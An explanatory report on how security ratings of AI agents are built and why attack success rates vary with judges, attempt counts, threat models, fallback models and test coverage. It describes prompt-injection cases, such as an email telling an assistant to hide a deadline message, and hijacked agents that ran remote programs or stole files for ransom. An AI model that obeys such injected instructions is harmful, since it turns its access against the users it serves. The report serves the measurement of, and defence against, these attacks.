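# Reliability and Reproducibility of Security Ratings for AI Agents

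## What a security rating of an AI agent is and how it is made

A security rating of an AI agent is a number, letter or rank that indicates how well the agent resists attack. Security companies, AI developers and government bodies publish such ratings, one at a time or in scorecards that cover dozens of products. A rating such as "6% attack success rate" or "grade B" depends on which version of the product the testers chose, which attacks they tried and what they counted as a successful attack. Changing any of these choices can change the result, sometimes by tens of percentage points.

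### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by reading mail, running code or browsing. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop, whereas a bare model takes one prompt and returns one response. The agent observes the current state of things, such as a file or a program's output, picks an action, carries it out and reasons about the result, then repeats these steps until it has finished the task. Some papers in the review use "agent" for a single model with tools, while others use it for a team of models with planners, critics and shared memory. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the permissions, the safeguards and the logging.

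Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to agents generally receiving the developer's trusted instructions and the task data as one combined input, with no firm line between instructions to follow and data to read. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the user types the hostile text. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in a webpage, document or tool output that the agent later retrieves, and the user is the victim.

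*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in attacking agents and gives a mild example. A user asks an email assistant to check for anything urgent. One of the messages is a fake marketing email containing an instruction to mark a certain deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant follows the instruction, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

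A chatbot that reads the same injected text could give a misleading answer, but a person would still have to act on it, whereas an email assistant changes the mailbox itself. The possible harm depends mostly on the agent's permissions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that does little inside a tightly confined agent could leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. Practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An ordinary email assistant has all three from the start. In CAISI's tests, hijacked agents even downloaded and ran a program from an untrusted address, which would give the attacker control of the user's computer.

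### Kinds of rating and their users

Most of this report concerns ratings from attack tests, in which a team attacks the agent and counts the attacks that succeed. A current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For other ratings, an assessor studies documents and the agent's architecture to see what the agent can reach and which controls its maker has built in. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* maps 100 agents this way. Automated scanners, such as the open-source tool Garak, run a set of ready-made attacks against a system. RiskRubric, from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance (2025), bases its letter grades partly on such automated attacks.

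These methods yield different evidence. An attack test shows what an agent did under particular attacks. A document review can show how much damage a hijacked agent could do, including damage no tester thought to try, but it mostly has to assume that the controls work as described. Scanning is cheap enough to cover many products and repeat every month, but it finds only what its stock of attacks can trigger. At its launch, RiskRubric graded models rather than agents, so a buyer would still have to ask about the tools and permissions that the finished product adds.

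Publishers of ratings mention buyers more than any other audience. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says its grades are useful for procurement, deployment and governance, and F5, a security vendor with its own 0-to-100 score for agents, promotes its research for model selection and procurement. These are the publishers' own accounts of what their ratings are for, and are weaker evidence that buyers have based purchases on the ratings.

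Developers use ratings more narrowly, to see whether a change helped. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results with and without an extra safeguard that inspects what tools return before the model acts on it. In one coding test, the safeguard cut the share of successful attacks from 56.87% to 12.80%. Governments want to know how secure agents are across the field, and CAISI worked with Gray Swan, its British counterpart and several AI developers on the competition paper by Dziemian and colleagues. An insurer pricing cover for a company that runs agents could also use a rating, but it would need an expected loss in money, and an attack success rate is only one input to that calculation.

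A developer comparing two versions of an agent can use an artificial test as long as it stays the same, but a buyer or regulator needs a test that resembles the attacks the agent will actually face. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Amy Chang, head of AI threat research at Cisco, frames the buyer's question as how well the model holds up against attackers who adapt over many turns. A score from single, unvarying prompts doesn't measure that.

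### From a test to a number

A simple, hypothetical email assistant can show how a test-based rating is made. It reads a mailbox, marks and moves messages, and sends replies.

The testing team first fixes the system and the threat model. The system is exactly what is being tested, in this example version 1.2 of the assistant with its normal permissions and safeguards switched on. Settings can change the result. Help Net Security reports that in Cisco's tests of chat models, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, from 88%. The threat model states who the attacker is, what they know and control, and how often they may try. The attacker in this example can send the user one email and never sees what the assistant does with it. Dziemian and colleagues let their attackers see the preceding conversation and know exactly which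 tool call to trigger, so they treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

The team then writes 20 attack scenarios. Each scenario is a test situation with a user task, a place where the attack enters and a harmful action the attacker wants. In one, the task is to summarise the day's mail, the attack enters through a marketing email, and the harmful action is to mark the deadline message as read. The team writes one hostile email for each scenario and does not change it afterwards, which makes this a static attack set. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the agent behaves. Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than static ones. When CAISI and British colleagues developed new attacks specifically against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack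 to 81% for the best new one.

The team then runs the attacks. An attempt is one run of one attack in one scenario. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, the team makes five attempts per scenario, 100 in all.

An agent's measured attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues count every try as an attempt, which gives 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. If they counted only the 67,634 submissions, the rate would be 12.8%.

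After each run a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. A judge can be a rule, a program, a model or a person. For the invented assistant it is a short program that searches the log for the tool call the attacker wanted, naming the exact message. It finds six. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful:

ASR = successes ÷ attempts = 6 ÷ 100 = 6%.

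In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user. One judge checked the agent's tool calls and another scored its final reply, so an attack did not count toward the ASR if the agent took the harmful action and then told the user about it.

The team now grades severity, meaning how bad each success would be. Four of the six successes buried the deadline message, which the team rates medium. One moved a newsletter to the wrong folder, rated low, and one forwarded a colleague's email to a stranger, rated high. All six count equally in the ASR. CAISI ran five harmful tasks with an average success rate of 57%. The tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom for them.

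Aggregation combines the separate results into a rating, which depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Attacks on the assistant succeeded in 6% of attempts, but in 3 of the 20 scenarios, or 15%. If the six successful attacks had each been in a different scenario, the scenario figure would have been 30% and the attempt figure still 6%. The two figures can differ more in real tests. Anthropic reports that in one coding test by Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%). The attacker could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario.

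Other publishers count differently. Gray Swan's tracker gives the chance of a compromise within 15 attacks, which ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Comparing the invented assistant's 6% with that 2.3% would mean comparing one attempt with 15. The scales also run in different directions, with better security indicated by a lower ASR but a higher F5 score.

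Finally, the team publishes the rating. It could release only the line "6%, version 1.2", or add the settings, scenarios, attacks and judge so that others can check the work. If it releases everything, developers may train later models on the test. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but only a small part of the attack texts.

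### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

A rating can be trustworthy in several senses. It is repeatable if the same team gets consistent results when it reruns the same test on the same system. It is reproducible if another team gets consistent results by carrying out the test from its description. It is valid to the extent that it measures the resistance or risk it claims to measure.

Suppose the team reruns its 100 attempts ten times and gets exactly six successes every time. Real agents are rarely this consistent, but in this example the rating is perfectly repeatable. Someone then reads the logs by hand and finds 18 other attempts in which the attacker told the assistant to hide one message and it marked the entire inbox as read. This also hid the target message, but the judge checked only for a call that named that message, so it recorded these attempts as failures. The attack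 therefore succeeded in 24 of the 100 attempts, but every rerun will still produce a rating of 6%. A second team that builds the same judge from the published description will also get 6%, so the rating is reproducible as well.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge a team uses from an ideal judge, or "oracle", that applies the true criteria for success. The ASR averages the actual judge's verdicts over the attempts the team ran. Readers of a rating care about the probability that an attack succeeds by the oracle's standard, across all the attacks that the threat model covers. The published 6% is an estimate of that probability. More runs reduce the error due to chance but do not change the judge's 18-point error.

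The criteria can also be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, and the result would still have no bearing on safety.

Something close to the invented case has happened in Gray Swan's tests of Anthropic's models. Anthropic discloses that some of the test runs in its earlier system cards were labelled "without thinking", meaning that the model acted without first writing out its reasoning, when the models had in fact been thinking. A default in Anthropic's interface had changed, so newer models reasoned unless the tester explicitly switched reasoning off. Rerunning the same script would have produced the same mislabelled runs each time. Gray Swan later identified the error, and Anthropic's September card uses the correct settings.

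The choice of attacker can reduce a rating's validity far more than a wrong label can. The 2.68% success rate against Claude Opus 5 came from an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded 90.93% of the time on the same scenarios, with the same 200 attempts at each. The first figure was based on 8,000 attempts, so chance explains almost none of the gap. That figure was probably a sound measurement of what one attacker could do and a very poor guide to what a better one could do. The second figure doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed either, since few real attackers can practise on the exact scenarios they will target. Anthropic regards it as a stress test under a highly permissive threat model, and plans to use the stronger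 attacker for its main coding benchmark from now on.

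## Fixing what is rated: the system, the attacker and the number of tries

The 2.68% and 90.93% for Claude Opus 5 are estimates of two different quantities, one for each of Gray Swan's attackers. A team therefore has to define the quantity before it starts counting, and anyone comparing two ratings has to check that both teams defined it the same way.

### Defining the quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues set out a framework for doing this in jailbreaking, which means getting a chat model to comply with a harmful request, but it applies to agents with little change. They treat an ASR as a medical statistician treats the survival rate in a trial. The trial's patients are a sample, used to estimate the survival rate among all the patients who might get the treatment. An ASR likewise estimates an underlying "attack success probability", which has no definite value until the team has settled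 four things.

The success criterion is the exact rule for what counts as a successful attack. The goal distribution describes which harmful goals attackers have and how common each one is. The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and limits. The aggregation rule turns the outcomes of single attempts into a result, for example by counting a goal as achieved if any of 50 attempts succeeds.

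For the invented email assistant, the criterion might be that the targeted message ends up hidden from the user, by whatever means. The 20 scenarios, weighted equally, stand in for the goal distribution, and the conditions are the limits the team has already set on the attacker. The assistant's two ratings, 6% and 15%, differ only in their aggregation rule.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity means that each ASR is a sound measurement of its own probability, which requires scenarios that represent the goals and a judge that applies the criterion correctly. A judge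 that makes more mistakes on one agent than on another can make two equally secure agents look unequal.

The distribution of attackers' goals is the hardest part to supply, because nobody has good data on what people who attack agents want. Weighting all goals equally is convenient, but no such data supports it. This matters more for estimating how often real attacks will succeed than for comparing two agents on the same scenarios, where the result at least holds for that mix of goals.

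### Best of 392 against one try

Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear failure of conceptual coherence in older research on Llama 2, a chat model Meta released in 2023. In that research, Huang and colleagues proposed a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established method that searches for text to add to the end of the prompt.

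For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps on each prompt and then sampled a single response. For their own method, they sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Their method's 0.89 is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 is the chance that a single response does. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 tries. A fairer comparison would have taken the best of 392 strings that GCG produced during its search.

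Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per prompt at every setting. The one-try rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. In another test, they sent 160 harmful prompts without a jailbreak to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The two evaluations used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, a sophisticated attack would have gained only five points over repeating the plain prompts.

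The success rate in a test of agents also depends on what is counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. The rate is 100% when counted by target behaviour, because participants got every model to commit every behaviour at least once.

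The success rate also depended on the attacker's route. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The two routes had different mixes of harmful goals, but that can't explain the gap, which was even wider among prohibited actions alone (36.8% versus 4.2%).

### Model, product and surface

Anthropic reports prompt injection results separately for each surface, the kind of environment in which the agent works. Its *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers coding, web browsing and computer use (operating a desktop through its graphical interface). The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four models with thinking switched on. The last column adds auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which scans tool outputs and blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

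| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is very hard to hijack while coding but almost as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8 while browsing. Sonnet 5 does better than Opus 5 on two surfaces and worse on the third. A single ranking of the four models would hide these differences. The surfaces were also tested differently. An automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, whereas the browser attacks came from professional human testers and had 10 attempts each. Better attacks may explain some of Mythos 5's jump from 0.45% to 29.7%.

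The same setting can make a model easier to attack on one surface and harder to attack on another. Turning off thinking raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

The results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, differed even more between environments. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that no attack succeeded in a coding environment across 200 attempts. In computer use with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's July test of computer use had 14 scenarios, so they are probably the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. With 14 scenarios, each one changes the rating by about seven percentage points.

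The browser results show how much a product's security can differ from that of the model inside it. Auto mode cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to one in 1,290 attempts. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstated this result, though the article explains that no attacks succeeded only when auto mode was on.

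Many users have neither of the configurations Anthropic tested. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, which always scans tool results, even when auto mode is off. No Cowork user therefore has the unprotected agent that produced the 3.70% rate, and users who leave auto mode off have partial protection, for which Anthropic gives no browser rate. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without these safeguards may have a rate closer to 3.70%, but its tools and permissions will differ from Cowork's.

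The zero also applies only to a particular kind of attacker. In its September card, Anthropic repeats the browser test with 110 scenarios and again finds no successful attacks against Opus 5 in auto mode. Anthropic says the attacks came from testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Chouldechova and colleagues call these transfer attacks, as opposed to direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the target itself. Neither test measures how often an attacker would succeed after practising on Opus 5 with auto mode running. Even for transfer attacks, finding no successes is consistent with a small positive success rate.

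### When another model answers

A product can contain more than one model. When Claude Fable 5.1 receives a request that looks like risky cybersecurity or biology work, a classifier can pass it to an older model to answer. Anthropic first included this fallback in its prompt injection tests in September, so those ratings describe the models working together, not Claude Fable 5.1 alone.

Gray Swan's older coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but Anthropic found that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, had answered 95% of the requests. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to the fallback and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker had a success rate of 56.87%, but all of its successes also came through the fallback, and none came from Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers.

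The 9.26% is a reasonable rating of the product for someone who uses it with fallback on, but it is nearly useless for judging whether Anthropic's newer model resists injection better than its older one. The zeros don't settle that question either, because Fable 5.1 answers only the requests that pass the classifier, and those may carry weaker attacks.

Fallback also makes ratings of the same model hard to compare over time. Opus 5's coding rate with thinking on was 0.56% in July and 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks in this test, stayed at about 0.3%, which suggests that fallback caused most of Opus 5's rise.

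The effect varies between tests. Gray Swan also maintains the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, a fixed set of attacks that it selected from public competitions. Fable 5.1 fell back in 23% of runs on this benchmark, but the attack success rate was nearly the same with the fallback model (0.06%) as without it (0.07%).

The mixture also keeps changing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2, released in November, still hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, but Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1. Even if the two Fable models were equally resistant, the old coding rating would probably not apply to the new product.

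### From one try to many

Ratings often state the chance that an attacker succeeds within some number of tries. If every try has the same probability p of success, and the outcome of one try doesn't affect the next, then each try fails with probability 1 − p and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The within-k success rate is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table below uses published results to check whether a buyer can work out the risk from a persistent attacker by applying this formula to a one-try rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates on a Gray Swan benchmark for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The other rows come from Anthropic's July card, with thinking on and no added safeguards for the Claude models. For coding, computer use and the browser, the one-try rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the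 reported rate is the share of scenarios with at least one success.

| Model and test | One-try rate | Tries | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
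| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every case. For Opus 5 on IPI, the gap is small and partly due to rounding, since the formula would give 2.2% for a true one-try rate of 0.15%. The other gaps are far too large for rounding to explain.

The main reason is that some scenarios are harder than others. In computer use, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, and all of these were in the same scenario. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of the other 13 scenarios, and none succeeded.

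If scenario i has its own success rate p_i and tries within a scenario are independent, the within-k rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over the scenarios. Extra tries add little where p_i is already high, so for a given average one-try rate p, the within-k rate is highest when all scenarios are equally hard, where it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. It is lowest when attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never in the rest, where it equals p. For Opus 4.5, which has a one-try rate of 4.7%, the rate within 100 tries can be anywhere from 4.7% to 99%.

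A simple mixture reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly. Suppose that these attacks never achieve 37% of the attacker's goals and achieve each of the other 63% on 7.5% of tries. The success rate is then 4.7% for one try, 34% within 10 tries and 63% within 100. Other mixtures would fit as well but give different rates at 1,000 tries. In this one, the rate stays at 63% however many more tries the attacker makes. If the remaining 37% of goals have tiny but positive success rates instead, the overall rate keeps rising. The Llama 2 experiment also showed how small success rates add up over many tries. More random settings raised the success rates of many prompts slightly above zero, so the best-of-49 rates climbed while the one-try rates barely moved.

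Attacks also differ in strength, so the success rate over several tries depends on what counts as a "try". Suppose a scenario has 50 stored attacks, of which one always works and 49 never do. The one-try rate for a randomly chosen attack is 2%. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it 15 times still succeeds 2% of the time, while one who sends 15 different attacks succeeds 30% of the time. The formula predicts 26%, which is too high for the first attacker and too low for the second.

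Published tests do not always define k precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Anthropic defines the IPI figures as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after k attempts, which could mean either different attacks or reruns. The July version had 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, or about 40 each, so 15 attempts at a scenario could all have been different attacks. In the coding and computer-use tests, k is the 200 attempts that an automated attacker makes at one scenario. Readers could work out within-k rates from a table of success rates for each scenario, but Anthropic's tables give only the overall share of successes and the number of scenarios broken.

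Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, built from the 2025 challenge, counts queries per target behaviour. It contains 4,700 attacks that had already worked in the competition and passed a stricter judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives curves for 19 models. With one query, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With 10 queries most were close to 100%, and with 100 the models differed little. A developer comparing them would have learned more from the one-query results. Claude models later resisted the attacks so well that their near-perfect scores no longer distinguished one release from the next, so Anthropic stopped reporting ART in 2026.

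Opus 5 may well be much more resistant than Opus 4.5, but the fall from 33.6% within 10 tries to 2.0% within 15 does not measure the improvement, because the two figures come from different benchmarks with different attacks. Even within IPI, Opus 5's rate for 15 tries rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks and included fallback.

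The right k depends on the attacker. Someone who targets one person's assistant may get only a few tries before the person notices, but an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If such emails hijack the assistant 0.2% of the time on average, the attacker can expect two victims per thousand inboxes, even if the successes are concentrated in a few emails. The chance of at least one victim is 86% if each inbox is an independent try, but much lower if most emails never work on anyone and a rare one works on many people.

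### What developers publish

Few developers publish enough data for any of these calculations. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had too little in common for a buyer to compare the companies' own numbers. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave injection results for four surfaces and showed how the rates grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered one surface, connectors to outside services, and gave a single score against known attacks. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with 97 tasks and gave no figures for repeated attempts.

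The IPI benchmark comes closer to a like-for-like comparison because it runs the same attacks against models from several developers. In July, the within-15 rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The systems still differed slightly, because the Claude models ran without additional safeguards while the others ran on their public endpoints, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have helped the other models, so this difference can't explain Claude's lower rate.

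However, a model that competitors had attacked directly is at a disadvantage, since many of the benchmark's attacks suit its weaknesses. Anthropic warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not comparable for this reason, and in September it left such models out. This makes the comparison fairer, but all the remaining rates are for attacks that people developed against other models.

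## Choosing the attacks: how much coverage is adequate

A low attack success rate can mean that an agent resists attack, or that the testers never tried the attacks that would have worked. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know the test's coverage, which is the share of the relevant attacks, entry points and harmful actions that it includes. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant attacks, so testers need another standard for deciding when they have tried enough.

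### Dimensions of coverage

Coverage has at least seven dimensions, and a test can be thorough on one and thin on another.

Attack type is the strategy that gets the agent to obey, such as impersonating the developer. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies in their competition. They listed the three most successful for each of three kinds of agent, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. A team that tests a coding agent with the attacks that work best on email assistants could easily miss the ones that work on coding agents.

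The second and third dimensions are the entry point and the harmful action, which every scenario specifies. CAISI ran its hijacking experiments on AgentDojo. AgentDojo at first had no scenarios for running a remote program, stealing data in bulk or sending personalised phishing emails, so its earlier scores gave no evidence about these harms. CAISI added all three, and the agent frequently complied.

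The tools an agent acts through are a fourth dimension, and the human language of the task and the attack is a fifth. An English-only test gives no direct evidence of how secure an agent is when it works in a Korean mailbox. Interactions range in length from a single turn to multiple sessions, as when an attack stays in the agent's memory until a later session. Attacker effort includes time, skill, computing power and knowledge of the agent's safeguards, as well as the number of tries.

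Two tests from 2026 differ on most of these dimensions. One is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The other is the benchmark for command-line agents in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| Dimension | Arena | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | Whatever participants thought of | Attacks written in advance |
| Entry point | One fixed place per scenario | File names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output, archives |
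| Harmful action | One in each of 41 scenarios | 56, in five categories |
| Tools | Simulated apps, code repositories, graphical interfaces | A command line |
| Length | One agent turn, with several tool calls if needed | Long tasks with many steps |
| Attacker effort | 464 people who could revise an attack after seeing the response | No revision, one run per combination |

The Arena has much stronger attackers, but INFUSE tests far more combinations of task and attack than the Arena's 41, because it pairs each of its 40 tasks with many different attacks. An agent that does well on one may still do poorly on the other.

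### Many attempts, few scenarios

Publishers like to state the number of attempts, which is usually the largest number they have. It can hide how few situations they tested.

Suppose an upgrade lets the invented email assistant open attachments, web pages and shared documents, and manage a calendar. Its testers identify six entry points and eight harmful actions, which gives a grid of 48 cells. They make 1,000 attempts, distributed as follows.

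| Entry point | Hide mail | Forward mail | Send phishing | Delete mail | Add mail rule | Leak login code | Change calendar | Share file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | 280 | 220 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Attachment | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web page | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calendar invitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Shared document | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
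| Contact record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attempts cover nine of the grid's 48 cells. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in each of those nine and 30% of the time in each of the other 39, the team will publish a rate of about 2%, while the average over all 48 cells is about 25%. Another 10,000 attempts in the same nine cells would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 25%.

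Spreading the 1,000 attempts evenly would put about 21 in each cell, and adding more cells would lower that number. Twenty-one attempts would give an 89% chance of finding a weakness that attackers can exploit on 10% of tries, but only a 19% chance of finding one they can exploit on 1% of tries.

The Arena's roughly 272,000 attempts covered 41 scenarios, or about 7,000 per scenario. They provide a lot of evidence about those scenarios but much less about any that weren't tested.

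### Lists and grids

The cheapest standard of adequacy is a published list. A team runs at least one test for every item and declares the list covered.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has published one for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has ten categories: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The list is useful for testers who have thought only about hostile emails, but its categories mix causes with consequences. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten. One injected document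 that makes an agent misuse a tool and run code could count towards three categories, so a test that covers six of the ten might still be very narrow.

The research organisation MITRE maintains a longer catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026). It sorts techniques for attacking AI systems under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims, and labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised. Testers short of time could start with the realised ones. But many entries describe things an attacker does without touching the agent, such as searching academic journals for papers on the target's models. Testing attacks on the agent can't cover these, so the percentage of ATLAS that a test covers means little until the team removes the entries that don't apply.

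Both lists also record what people already know about. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that OWASP designed its categories in response to incidents, and Help Net Security reports that most new attack data comes from coding agents, so less may be known about attacks on other agents. MITRE (2026) says that one project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. A team that had covered every ATLAS technique before that expansion would have incomplete coverage after it, even if the team had changed nothing.

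A tick also doesn't show how thoroughly a type of attack was tested, because one weak attempt earns the same tick as a month of expert work. Defenders often colour in a heatmap of the techniques they can detect from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. MITRE now offers a partial remedy, a method for measuring how deep and effective that detection is. Ratings of agents need a similar measure, such as the number of different attacks tried for each tick.

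Filling a grid is more demanding than completing a list because it requires testing combinations. INFUSE, for example, crosses 40 tasks with 56 attacks, which allows up to 2,240 combinations per model, though Nguyen and colleagues ran only those in which the task offered the attack a suitable entry point. Across 19 models, they collected 26,220 runs without defences. A language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful on average, and rates for individual tested models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

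The benchmark tested some models on far more combinations than others. Gemma 3 12B had 1,977 runs and Gemini 3 Flash Preview only 94. Their attack success rates are similar, at 18.7% and 20.2%, but the second covers less than a twentieth as many combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending cap cut its runs short. If a run ends at step 12, an attack can't succeed at step 30, even if that combination appears to have been tested.

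The choice of cells can also change the result greatly. To test defences, Nguyen and colleagues selected 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without defences, the success rate on this subset was 58.2%, about three times the benchmark average. This selection was reasonable because a defence's benefit can be measured only where attacks otherwise succeed, and they caution against applying the reductions to the full benchmark. Explicit warnings in the prompt cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but a vendor that quoted only this fall would exaggerate the benefit to buyers.

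INFUSE varies tasks and attacks but runs its main grid in a single harness. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations that had worked in that harness and replayed them with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since they selected combinations that had succeeded once, and a lucky success often fails on a second run even in the same harness. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a full grid for one harness as a full grid for another.

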